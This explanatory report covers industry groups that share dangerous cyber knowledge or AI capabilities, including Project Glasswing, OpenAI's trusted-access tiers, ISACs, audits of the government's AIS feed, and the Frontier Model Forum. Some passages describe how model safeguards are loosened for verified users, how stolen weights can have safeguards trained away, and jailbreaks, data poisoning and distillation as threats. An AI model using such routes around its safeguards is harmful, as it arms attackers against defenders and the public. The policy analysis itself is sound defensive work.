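# Industry consortia for the controlled use of dual-use AI, and their track record

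## What is being pooled, and by what kinds of group?

Some AI models can find weaknesses in software, and write the code to exploit them, better than all but the best human specialists. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at this for general release. It instead gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, under a scheme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

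The software world already had ways of sharing dangerous knowledge within a limited circle. Competing banks warn each other of attacks, researchers privately tell software makers about flaws, and Microsoft briefs security firms shortly before it publishes its monthly fixes. Anthropic's scheme, and a similar one at its rival OpenAI, instead share a tool that produces such information. Much of what follows depends on how far the older groups' experience applies to sharing a tool.

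### One flaw, from discovery to installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. (NIST, the US standards agency, uses a broader definition that also takes in weak procedures and internal controls.)

In an invented example, a free software library unpacks compressed files, and thousands of other programs rely on it, including the system through which a hospital receives scans. Two volunteers, its maintainers, look after the library in their evenings. Each compressed file specifies the length of its own name. The library sets aside 256 bytes of memory for the name, then copies in however many bytes the file specifies, without checking that they fit. Someone who sends a file with a 5,000-byte name can overwrite the neighbouring memory and, with some skill, leave instructions there that the hospital's computer will run. The missing check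 is the vulnerability, and the doctored file is an exploit, which is code or a method that makes use of a vulnerability.

A flaw is a zero-day while its maintainers don't know about it and so have no fix. People use the term differently, which matters when comparing counts of zero-days. One definition in CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* covers any flaw that becomes public before a fix exists, even if the maintainers had known about it for months.

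The phases in CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* are discovery, reporting, validation, repair, publication and deployment. In the invented case, a researcher spots the missing check on day 1, perhaps with an AI model's help. Maintainers get many false alarms and will want evidence, so she builds a "proof of concept", a harmless exploit that only opens the calculator on her own machine. On day 3 she writes privately to the two volunteers. They reproduce the fault and judge it serious. By day 20 they have a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and she confirms that it works. The patch here is one added line that rejects over-long names. On day 30 they publish it with an explanation, and the flaw gets a CVE number, which identifies its entry in a public catalogue. Each disclosed vulnerability has one record there so that, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, professionals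 can be sure they are discussing the same issue.

The hospital cannot easily take the scan system offline, so it stays vulnerable until it installs the patch on day 75. Meanwhile, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the library, notice the added line and work out what it is for. Between day 30 and day 75, the hospital is arguably in more danger than it was before anybody found the flaw.

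The ability to write exploits is a dual-use capability because it serves both attack and defence. A researcher's proof of concept may differ from a criminal's exploit by a few lines of code.

### Four kinds of group

An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, is a membership body through which organisations in one sector, such as banking or electricity, warn each other of threats. A US presidential directive of May 1998 authorised each critical infrastructure sector to set one up. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight*, members govern the centres, usually through nonprofit companies. The National Council of ISACs, their coordinating body, now has 28 member organisations.

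Staff at FS-ISAC, the financial sector's centre, vet and approve applicants. Under its *Operating Rules*, the centre turns members' reports into alerts that don't identify the sender, and members may not share anything labelled amber or red outside the membership. Only the original recipients may see red items because, as FS-ISAC puts it, misuse could affect someone's "privacy, reputation or operations". A leak from an ISAC like this one lets outsiders learn that a bank has had trouble and attackers learn which of their methods the banks have noticed, but it doesn't necessarily give anyone a new way into a bank's systems.

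The invented flaw went through coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* defines this as gathering information from finders, coordinating its sharing among those concerned, and disclosing the flaws and their remedies. (CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center, is a US body that has done this work since 1988.) There is no standing membership. A group forms around one flaw and has no further purpose once the fix is out. The finder chooses whom to tell, normally the maker and sometimes also a coordinator, who brings in other makers with the same problem. They keep the flaw secret for an agreed period, called the embargo. A leak during the embargo gives attackers a zero-day, possibly with a working exploit, when users can do little about it.

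In an early-warning programme, a software maker tells chosen security firms about flaws before it tells the public. Under the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft sends makers of antivirus and intrusion-detection products technical details and, occasionally, proof-of-concept code ahead of its monthly security update. Their products can then block attacks on computers that don't yet have the patch. Microsoft sets the entry conditions and publishes them in its *MAPP Criteria*. A leak of this material exposes flaws that Microsoft is about to fix and spares attackers much of the work needed to exploit them.

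The newest kind is the trusted-access programme, in which an AI developer gives verified users a stronger model, or the usual model with fewer restrictions. Glasswing began as the first type, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber has mostly been the second. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses at three levels of access to a request concerning a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit. With trusted access, the same model wrote one, along with a vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to run it against a live site and offered a defensive check instead. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available only to a smaller group under stronger verification, built the live attack and tested it on a local copy. OpenAI did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, but it was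 more permissive.

These checks on people exist because the models are dual-use. Safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with misuse) have to separate good requests from bad ones, but with dual-use models the two can be worded identically. Anthropic admitted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model. When a request doesn't reveal its purpose, a developer can look at who is asking. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's April policy as a shift from limiting what models do towards verifying who uses them.

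In a trusted-access programme, the developer decides who gets access. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has been absorbing the Glasswing members since October 2026, the company sets three tiers, vets applicants and may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It consults the US government only on the top tier. Unlike the members of an ISAC, who govern it, members of a trusted-access programme are customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) called the result a new power centre in cybersecurity.

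### Leaking a warning and leaking a capability

Suppose someone inside the embargo leaks the hypothetical flaw on day 10. The damage is limited to that flaw, which gives attackers one way into the programs that use one library. The maintainers can release the patch early, and the leak becomes less useful to attackers as more computers install it. The leak may stay partly useful, though, if the flaw is a "forever day", meaning that no patch will come or that an owner will never install it. CERT/CC suggests that forever days may be more common in industrial and safety-critical equipment than in office systems.

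A thief who gets a member's login to a model like Mythos can use it to look for flaws in a software library, then a make of router, then a hospital's records system, and keep any he finds. The developer can end the search if it notices the odd usage and closes the account, but it cannot take back the flaws he has already found. If it has kept records of his session, it can at least find out what those flaws were and warn the maintainers. Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data so that it can monitor misuse.

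Theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is even worse. Someone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how it is used. They can also remove its safeguards by further training and pass copies on to others. The developer cannot stop them by closing an account or recalling the file.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* lists ways a capability can escape, including weight theft, unauthorised access and distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the answers of the first. Distillation falls between the other two, since the imitator ends up with weights, though perhaps those of a weaker model. The paper also points out that restricting a model to a few defenders makes it a more valuable target, and that its security then depends on the developer, its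 contractors and every partner. But the partners do not all carry the same risk. Glasswing members reach Mythos over the network, through Anthropic or a large cloud company, so a careless ordinary member could let outsiders use the model but could hardly leak its weights.

In practice, a trusted-access programme ends up holding both sorts of secret. Members use the model to find flaws, which then go through coordinated disclosure. The programme thus builds up a stock of unpatched zero-days, which could leak even if the model never did. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it published cryptographic hashes of many findings. These digital fingerprints let the company prove later that it held the details in April, without revealing them now.

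A restricted capability also spreads without a leak, because other developers catch up. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt report that within weeks of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released a model with nearly the same scores on cybersecurity tests. They also estimate that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. A trusted-access programme mainly offers selected defenders a head start, which lasts only until attackers get an equal capability.

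### Promote, manage or deny

The idea of rationing a capability in defenders' favour predates Mythos. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) trace it to a May 2025 report in which they and their colleagues coined the term "differential access" for shaping access to AI cyber capabilities to favour defence.

They object that developers tended to ask what harm a capability could do, and to block it for everyone if the answer was alarming, without asking what defenders would lose. Blocking does not keep attackers away for long, because they can take an openly published model from just behind the frontier or steal a better one, and a state can build its own. Meanwhile, defenders, who keep to the rules, go without the capability. The 2025 report calls this an "offensive overhang".

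It proposes three approaches, which shade into one another:

- **Promote access** suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer releases the model openly, or pushes it towards defenders with early access and subsidies. Many people can then build on it, with little oversight of what they build.
- **Manage access** suits the middle range. The developer checks identities and sorts users into tiers. In the report's illustration a major operating-system maker gets nearly everything, while a vetted independent researcher may write proof-of-concept exploits but gets no detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else has the ordinary safeguards. This is laborious to run, and poorly drawn tiers widen the gap between rich and poor defenders.
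- **Deny by default** is for extreme cases, such as a model that would give a criminal gang the powers of a well-funded state. A handful of defenders get access under close supervision, or the developer keeps the model to itself and tests other people's systems for them. Misuse falls, but so does the number of people the model can help.

To choose, a developer scores the model from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state) in several areas of cyber work and uses the highest score. The developer then weighs how much damage a breach of each defender would do to others, and whether that defender can keep the model safe. The scale uses skill as a stand-in for risk because real-world risk is so difficult to estimate directly. This is probably the weakest part of the framework, and the paper concedes that much more work on concrete threats is needed to justify any particular restriction.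 It also predicts resistance from security researchers, whose field has long held that openness lets more people catch mistakes.

One of the report's example schemes resembles Glasswing. It is a "rapid response force" of what the report calls keystone defenders, organisations whose software or services many others depend on. An AI developer brings together a small, trusted group of them to look for vulnerabilities in their own products, ideally before the model is released, since a patch can take weeks or months to write and longer to reach users. Members would have to accept identity checks and monitoring. They might also need ways to cooperate without showing each other proprietary code, and the developer might remove unrelated dangerous skills from the model, such as those in biology. The report named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as possible participants, and all three were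 among Glasswing's launch partners eleven months later.

The paper classified that scheme as managed access. In April, Glasswing admitted a few dozen organisations and excluded the public, which looks closer to denial by default. The three-tier programme that has since taken it over is fairly ordinary managed access. OpenAI's approach was managed access from the spring, when Axios reported that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

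### What a track record has to show

All these groups aim to prevent harm, which is the hardest thing to measure because nobody can observe the attacks that did not happen. Vulnerabilities found are much easier to count, but the discovery on day 1 did nothing for the hospital until day 75. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also warn that faster discovery gives attackers more openings if system owners cannot keep up with the repairs. The nearest substitutes for measuring prevented harm are how many of the flaws received a patch, how many users installed it, and how often attackers exploited a flaw first.

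Leaks are easier to count, but any count is a minimum because anyone misusing someone else's login has reason to hide it. A record of no known leaks is stronger evidence of security when the programme logs and investigates use. The theft of one set of model weights would also matter more than the theft of many alerts.

Ee and Kraprayoon note that the first Glasswing members were mostly large US firms, while hospitals, utilities and port authorities run equally important systems with far fewer security staff. How much exclusion hurts depends on whether the benefits reach non-members. A fix to Linux helps everyone who installs it, whereas a model that guards one bank's own network doesn't protect other banks.

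Costs include computing, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Other burdens fall on people outside the group. Volunteers like the two in the invented case have to deal with every report from a model that can produce them nonstop. The public waits longer for a model that could be useful for much besides security, and until it is released, outsiders have few ways to check whether it is as dangerous as its developer believes.

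## How well have information sharing and analysis centres worked?

ISACs have existed since the late 1990s, and IT-ISAC, the technology sector's centre, thinks they have proved themselves. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, its 2025 post against the proposal for a separate AI-ISAC, argues that people once considered the centres ineffective and now want to found another whenever they notice a gap. But popularity is weak evidence that the centres work. The best numbers come from audits of a US government feed that carries the same sort of information as the ISACs.

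### How a centre works

The Clinton Administration (1998) explained the directive behind the ISACs in a white paper. According to the Office of Justice Programs' summary of the paper, officials would encourage industry to create a centre to gather and analyse companies' information and pass it to other companies and to the National Infrastructure Protection Center, an FBI unit.

The finance sector's centre, FS-ISAC, now keeps more distance from the government. It bars regulators from its channels, except for staff who need the warnings to protect the regulator's own systems. It shares a member's information with public agencies only with that member's permission. A bank may not want its supervisor to be among the first to learn that it has been breached.

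FS-ISAC assigns members to tiers based on their industry and their assets or revenue. The tier determines a member's annual dues, how many of its employees can log in, and whether an automated feed costs extra. US banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can choose to get only warnings that are critical to the whole sector.

Much of what members exchange consists of indicators of compromise. These are traces that other defenders can use to recognise the same attack, such as an internet address, a domain name or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file.

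Suppose a clerk at a mid-sized bank opens a fake invoice, and her computer starts contacting a domain registered the day before. The bank's security staff disconnect the machine and send the domain and the file's fingerprint to FS-ISAC. Software there checks that the sender is a member, extracts these indicators and compares them with earlier reports and commercial databases. An analyst assesses the submission and notices that an insurer reported the same file a few days earlier. FS-ISAC then alerts members in the relevant region without naming the bank.

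If a bank forgets to label a report, the centre treats it as amber. A second bank may then show the alert to employees who need it and to a security contractor who has agreed to keep it confidential, but not to the local power company. A green label would let the second bank tell the power company too, but not post the warning publicly, which a white label would allow. Recipients promise to follow these labels, but the labels don't physically stop anyone from forwarding an email. Members remain bound by them after they leave.

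A third bank subscribes to the automated feed, and its firewall blocks the domain before anyone there has read the alert. On Tuesday the attackers register a new domain for a few dollars, and blocking the old one now does little good. The analyst's description of the fake invoice stays useful for longer. A warning's value therefore depends on how fast it arrives and how much explanation it includes.

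### Audits of the government's feed

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in March 2016, after Congress passed an information-sharing act in 2015. AIS is free and voluntary, and its participants include federal agencies, companies, foreign governments and ISACs, which can relay the threat indicators to their own members.

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), CISA's parent department, has reviewed the scheme every two years. The figures below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) and include both indicators and "defensive measures", such as rules for detecting an attack.

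| Year | Participants | Items shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The volume of items shared is a poor measure of how well AIS was working. The volume collapsed in 2022 because one federal participant, which had supplied about 9 million items, stopped sharing. It recovered in 2024 because a private cybersecurity platform joined that March. This company supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. It added more than 4 million items to each collection. These were quite possibly the same items, in which case the total counts them twice. Without the company, the 2024 total would have been under 2.3 million.

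DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that auditors could not trace CISA's reported totals for 2019 and 2020 back to the databases. CISA had shut down its reporting dashboard in 2018 for lack of staff, and its employees had to ask a contractor to query the system.

For DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), auditors also asked ten federal agencies and seven private organisations about the quality of the indicators. Eleven of the 17 said the indicators lacked the background they needed to decide what to do, and six had to fill in the gaps from other sources. Five called the programme effective or helpful. DHS OIG interviewed eight organisations for its 2022 review and heard much the same. Users had also received false positives, including indicators that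 turned out to be harmless. Someone who gets an internet address with no explanation cannot tell whether it belongs to a criminal, used to belong to one, or belongs to a supplier whose emails the company needs.

CISA released an upgraded version of Automated Indicator Sharing in March 2022, with more room for context and a score showing whether CISA could corroborate an indicator. Participation fell again the next year. The inspector general blamed poor outreach. The programme had also been short of staff, and in 2018 its manager spent only a fifth of her time on it.

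Private users whom DHS OIG interviewed for its 2025 review found AIS useful. But only 10 of the 135 participants it approached gave any feedback, and the least satisfied had probably already stopped participating. The system costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each direct participant in 2024, although more organisations benefit because ISACs relay the feed. CISA promised to finish weighing the costs and benefits by the end of June 2026.

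None of these reviews measured how many attacks the indicators stopped. AIS is also an imperfect proxy for an ISAC, because FS-ISAC has analysts who assess each submission, which AIS users said they lacked. The audits are therefore better evidence about automated sharing without enough explanation than about ISACs.

### What the feeds contain

An academic study, *Reading the Tea leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019), defined measures for comparing public and commercial feeds of threat indicators. It found significant limitations in both coverage (the share of real threats that a feed lists) and accuracy (the share of a feed's entries that are real threats).

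Paying more doesn't obviously solve the problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the indicators of two leading commercial vendors with each other and with four large open feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was between 2.5% and 4.0%. When both vendors listed an indicator, one had it on average a month before the other, while the attackers in the invented case needed only a day to change domains.

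The low overlap could mean that each vendor sees only a small part of what attackers do, in which case pooling their data would help a great deal. It could also mean that the feeds contain a lot of bad data. Nobody has a complete list of attacks to check them against, but the accuracy problems that Li and colleagues found suggest that both explanations are partly right.

*Helping hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) studied a closer parallel to an ISAC, a large sharing community, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The community's members set out to catch attacks that exploited the pandemic, such as fake health sites. Strict checks kept false alarms rare but also filled the group's blocklist with ordinary phishing, which other systems already handled. Only 1.4% to 3.6% of the listed domains were related to COVID-19.

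Only a small share of the listed domains related to COVID, but existing detection systems already knew just 25.1% of these when the group listed them, compared with 58.4% of the whole list. The group thus added most on the problem that had brought its members together, which is a point in favour of organising centres by sector.

### Many receive, few contribute

Two of the 188 participants in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), the US Department of Homeland Security's programme for exchanging cyber threat indicators, contributed indicators in 2017, and nine of 252 did in 2018. The department's Office of Inspector General considered this shortage of contributors the main obstacle to better information. The same worry applies to ISACs, where most members may receive information without contributing any.

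That isn't necessarily a failure. Copying a warning takes almost no effort, so a member that shares nothing takes nothing away from the others. Some members may be free-riding, but many have little to report or nobody to report it. Small agencies and companies told the auditors that they could email a description of an attack but lacked the staff and technology to put it into AIS's machine-readable format. Local governments are in a similar position, and a town with one overworked IT person joins to receive warnings. In a 2024 survey cited in StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026), 80% of respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees.

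Paying customers also don't seem to want as many warnings as possible. In Bouwman and colleagues' 2020 study, 14 security professionals who used commercial services cared less about poor coverage than about saving their analysts' time. A centre that filters and explains a modest number of warnings may serve them better than one that forwards 10 million indicators.

Having few contributors does make a centre fragile, as happened with AIS when its biggest contributor left, and it limits what the centre can observe. MS-ISAC, the centre for state and local governments, partly avoids these problems by collecting data automatically, so a county can contribute without ever writing a report. It receives data from about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion-detection sensors, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). The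 number of networks a centre can observe is therefore probably a better measure than the number of members who send in reports.

### When MS-ISAC lost its federal money

For more than 20 years, federal subsidies let state and local governments join MS-ISAC for free. In March 2025 CISA cut $10 million, about half of the centre's budget, and the remaining federal funding ended that September (National Association of Counties, *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut*, 2026). The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs the centre, spent about $1 million a month of its own money to keep it running in 2025 and began charging fees.

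Membership fell 70%, from 18,574 organisations on the day the funding ended to 5,618 by mid-June 2026. About half of the remaining members belonged through 15 states that paid for all their localities.

In June, Cybersecurity Dive counted 2,895 organisations enrolled through paid state memberships. The Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services* gives the operator's preferred figure of nearly 28,000, which is more than the old peak but counts every organisation eligible to join under those memberships.

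Some governments left for reasons other than the value of the service, even though the fee is at most $1,495 for a government with an annual budget under $25 million. Kentucky judged the return on the investment too low, but Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost what a state official called "a shared operating picture". Other states had already passed their budgets when the fees were introduced. The old total also overstated how many members were active. When the operator began removing governments that had neither paid nor cancelled, it started with those that used few of the services. Membership has probably fallen more than use, though by how much is unclear.

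The effect on quality is also uncertain. The operator cut staff, and new members now get a self-guided tour of a web portal instead of a welcome session with a person. The data from devices and sensors dipped only slightly. John Gilligan, the operator's chief executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that the threat information was as good as before. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because a few hundred well-placed sensors can detect a widespread attack without help from thousands of small towns. Those towns, however, no longer receive the warnings.

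CISA still works with MS-ISAC on information sharing and offers state and local governments free tools, regional advisers and vulnerability assessments, but it has shrunk considerably. Governments have received conflicting information about whether federal grants can cover MS-ISAC dues. StateScoop reported that a Federal Emergency Management Agency bulletin let them use the grants for individual services but not for a membership that bundles many services, while the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* says the grants can pay for membership. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would restore the federal subsidy for MS-ISAC, according to GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026).

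### From sharing warnings to sharing a model

Some of this experience carries over to trusted-access programmes. An AI developer's totals for members and flaws found can make its programme look healthy, as similar totals did for AIS in 2024. Reports of flaws, like indicators, also need context, or recipients will spend hours working out whether each one matters.

Dependence on one supplier is a worse problem for a trusted-access programme, which has a single supplier by design, than for AIS, which came to rely on one without planning to. If the developer raises its prices or closes the programme, the change affects every member immediately. MS-ISAC's members had months between the first funding cut and the last, and most still didn't become paying members.

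The case for welcoming passive members is weaker for AI consortia. A bank's firewall can block a domain automatically, but if a model finds 50 flaws in a county's systems, the county has to check and repair them. Each additional user also takes up some of the developer's computing capacity, while sending an alert to one more town costs almost nothing.

Above all, an unused login to an AI model is still a target for theft, whereas an inactive ISAC member does little harm. MS-ISAC did well to reach 18,574 members, but it would be alarming if that many had access to a model like Mythos.

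Small governments nevertheless have a strong claim to some of the benefit. In May, the Senate Democrats' leader, Chuck Schumer, complained in a letter (Senate Democrats, 2026) that Glasswing and OpenAI's programme did not adequately account for the state and local governments that run critical infrastructure. He said it was the worst possible time to undercut MS-ISAC.

In September, MS-ISAC's operator and OpenAI announced a pilot that goes beyond sharing indicators. State and local governments and critical infrastructure operators will use OpenAI's technology to find, confirm and prioritise vulnerabilities and help repair them, according to StateScoop. An ISAC could also run such a model itself and send each member only the findings about its own systems. That would limit the number of accounts with access to the model, and the centre's analysts could remove false alarms before they reached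 a town with one IT employee.

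## Will rivals share what they know?

A small town that only receives an ISAC's warnings does little harm by staying silent. Silence matters more from a large company that knows something its competitors don't. The developers of the strongest AI models are in this position. If one of them finds a prompt that defeats its own safeguards, the same prompt may well work on its rivals' models. Warning them would make the public safer, but it would also take staff time and improve a competing product.

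### Why silence pays

Suppose six firms form a group to exchange warnings. Each contribution brings every other firm a benefit of 3 and puts a burden of 5 on the firm that makes it, partly from the work involved and partly from the risk of embarrassment. AVAR's *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* encourages security companies to share but acknowledges that sharing is hard and takes resources away from other activities.

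One contribution thus produces benefits of 15 at a cost of 5, so the group as a whole should want as many as possible. The table shows one firm's result, depending on what it and the other five do.

| | The other five share | The other five are silent |
|---|---|---|
| The firm shares | 10 | −5 |
| The firm is silent and stays in the group | 15 | 0 |
| The firm is silent and the group expels it | 0 | 0 |

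If silent firms can stay in the consortium, each firm does better by staying silent, whatever the others do. All six firms can work this out, and if they all stay silent, each gets 0 instead of 10. If silent firms are expelled, a firm gets 10 for sharing and 0 for staying silent.

An expulsion rule doesn't get a group started, though. A firm that shares alone loses 5, and with one partner it loses 2. It needs two partners to gain anything, and then it gains 1. A few founders therefore have to commit at about the same time.

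The example also assumes that every contribution is useful. If a firm can meet the rule by sending worthless material at a cost of 1, it ends up with 14, compared with the honest firm's 10. Reputation, however, encourages sharing, because security staff at competing firms deal with each other for years. Someone who never passes anything on may find that colleagues elsewhere stop calling, whatever the rules are.

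Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed that firms may refuse to share even if sharing costs them no work or embarrassment at all. In their model, two firms each decide how much to spend on security. Firm 1 chooses the spending x₁ that minimises

P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) · L₁ + x₁

Here L₁ is firm 1's loss if someone breaches its systems, and P₁ is the probability of a breach. Firm 2 spends x₂ and shares a fraction θ₂ of what it learns. Firm 1's spending and the knowledge it receives both make a breach less likely, with diminishing returns.

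In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of knowledge from the other firm protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose two identical firms would each spend $10 if they worked alone. If each shares half of what it learns, each spends $6.67 and receives knowledge worth $3.33, so both are as safe as before at two-thirds of the cost.

Now firm 1 stops sharing. Firm 2 must spend 10 again, and half of what it learns still goes to firm 1, which can cut its own spending to 5. Firm 1 saves another 1.67 because its partner spends more. Firm 2 no longer benefits from the arrangement, and if it stops sharing too, both firms spend 10. Gordon and colleagues concluded that firms left to choose for themselves would share nothing.

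They also found that sharing makes protection cheaper but doesn't always improve it. In one of their examples, a firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 once its partner starts sharing, and its probability of a breach rises slightly, from 1.85 to 1.94 in a thousand. The firm is better off because it saves more than the increase in its expected losses, but its customers may not be, since the model includes only the firms' own losses.

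One suggested remedy is to charge each firm for the other's actual losses, minus a fixed subsidy, so that it cares about a rival's breach as much as its own. The group would have to verify every loss and know how likely each member was to suffer a breach, which would be difficult among competitors. Expelling members that don't share information is cruder, but it only requires the group to notice which ones are silent.

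There was little evidence from practice at the time. Gordon and colleagues cited a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% notified an ISAC. That fits the theory, but some of those companies may not have belonged to an ISAC.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by adding customers to the model. A firm that shares details of a breach risks a leak, which would drive customers away, some of them to its rival. They mention a security company, Next Generation Software Services, that cut ties with CERT in 2003 after accusing CERT of passing the company's reports to third parties. But customers may have more confidence in two firms they know are cooperating on security.

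In this model the firms share some of their information but never all of it. The result isn't very informative, because Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the first bit of sharing gains a firm more than it costs and that the last bit costs more than it gains. Their other findings are more useful. When one firm shares more, its rival's best response is to share more too, and sharing increases further if one firm commits itself first. Large firms share more than small ones. Firms also share more when customers see their products as near substitutes, because sharing helps the rival to charge higher prices, which relieves the pressure on the sharer's own. (A competition authority might not be pleased to hear this.)

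On this account, AI developers should be fairly willing to share, because they are few and large and sell similar products. But the model predicts no sharing at all unless customers reward the cooperation. A company choosing between two AI models probably doesn't consider whether their developers exchange warnings. Customers of cybersecurity firms are more likely to care, and some of those firms belong to a group that requires members to contribute.

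### The Cyber Threat Alliance

The Cyber Threat Alliance is a nonprofit through which competing security companies exchange information about attacks. Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec started it in 2014. Its members sell protection, unlike the members of an ISAC, which are mostly potential victims such as banks. When one member adds another's information to its products, all its customers benefit.

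In 2017, the Alliance launched a new sharing platform and required members to automate their contributions and meet a daily minimum (The Hans India, 2017). It rewarded unique information that came with context, and it planned to base members' access on the value and volume of what they sent. The platform grouped material into "adversary playbooks", each of which collects everything known about one attack campaign. The playbooks should supply the context that users of the US government's feed had found lacking.

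Members must still share a minimum amount, which varies with the type of membership. SOCRadar, a security company and affiliate member of the Alliance, says it must share a minimum amount every week and leave out personal information. It also promotes its membership to customers, which is the kind of reward that Gal-Or and Ghose's model requires.

Requiring a minimum contribution does more to stop members from sending nothing than to stop them from sending useless data. Counting indicators encourages members to pad their submissions. Rewarding unique indicators helps only a little. Bouwman and colleagues found that commercial feeds hardly overlap, so almost anything a vendor sends is likely to be unique. The Alliance's best incentive is probably its reward for context, since a useful explanation is harder to fake than a long list of domains.

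Little is known about the results. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* listed the lack of a common way to measure success among four gaps that the founders had to close. It also acknowledged that many in the field dismiss such groups as marketing programmes, "long on promises, short on results", and predicted that these sceptics would be pleasantly surprised. On the Alliance's ninth anniversary, the company's research team, Unit 42, wrote that every shared indicator strengthens the security of communities worldwide. That can't be true of every indicator, because many turn out to be harmless or out of date.

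A better measure would be how often one member blocked an attack because of something another member had sent, and how much earlier it did so than it would have on its own. The Alliance's survival is some evidence that members benefit, since they would be unlikely to keep contributing for nine years to a group that helps their competitors if they got nothing back. But some of the benefit may be the marketing value of belonging.

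### The Frontier Model Forum

The closest equivalent among AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined, making six members, as in the example above. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about the risks of the most advanced models. Experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

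The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in AI models, not in ordinary software. They include jailbreaks (requests worded to get a model to bypass its safeguards) and data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from). Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon or attack computer networks.

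The second category could help a trusted-access programme. Suppose a man poses as a hospital's security officer to get access to a restricted model. The developer notices that he is looking for flaws in a power company's systems and closes his account. The next morning he applies to a rival's programme with the same forged papers. The first developer could stop him there by warning the rival, and would reveal almost nothing about its own technology.

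Sharing information about a capability of concern is more delicate. A developer that tells its rivals what its unreleased model can do gives them time to prepare, since their own models may soon do the same. But the developer also reveals how far ahead it is.

The Frontier Model Forum tries to limit the competitive harm of sharing information by restricting what recipients may do with it. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, safety tests and threat detection. A company may train its model to resist a jailbreak that a competitor reported, but presumably may not use the report to win over the competitor's customers. These restrictions are easier to enforce for files than for ideas, because a researcher who learns that a rival's model can do something surprising will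 still know that when planning the next experiment.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum had used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts in cybersecurity and biology. In May the Forum called the first year promising and credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives the number of items exchanged or an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it.

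### A shared interest in stopping copiers

The most specific report of members working together concerns the copying of their models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", the unauthorised use of their models' answers to train imitations. According to the news site Claw Times, OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

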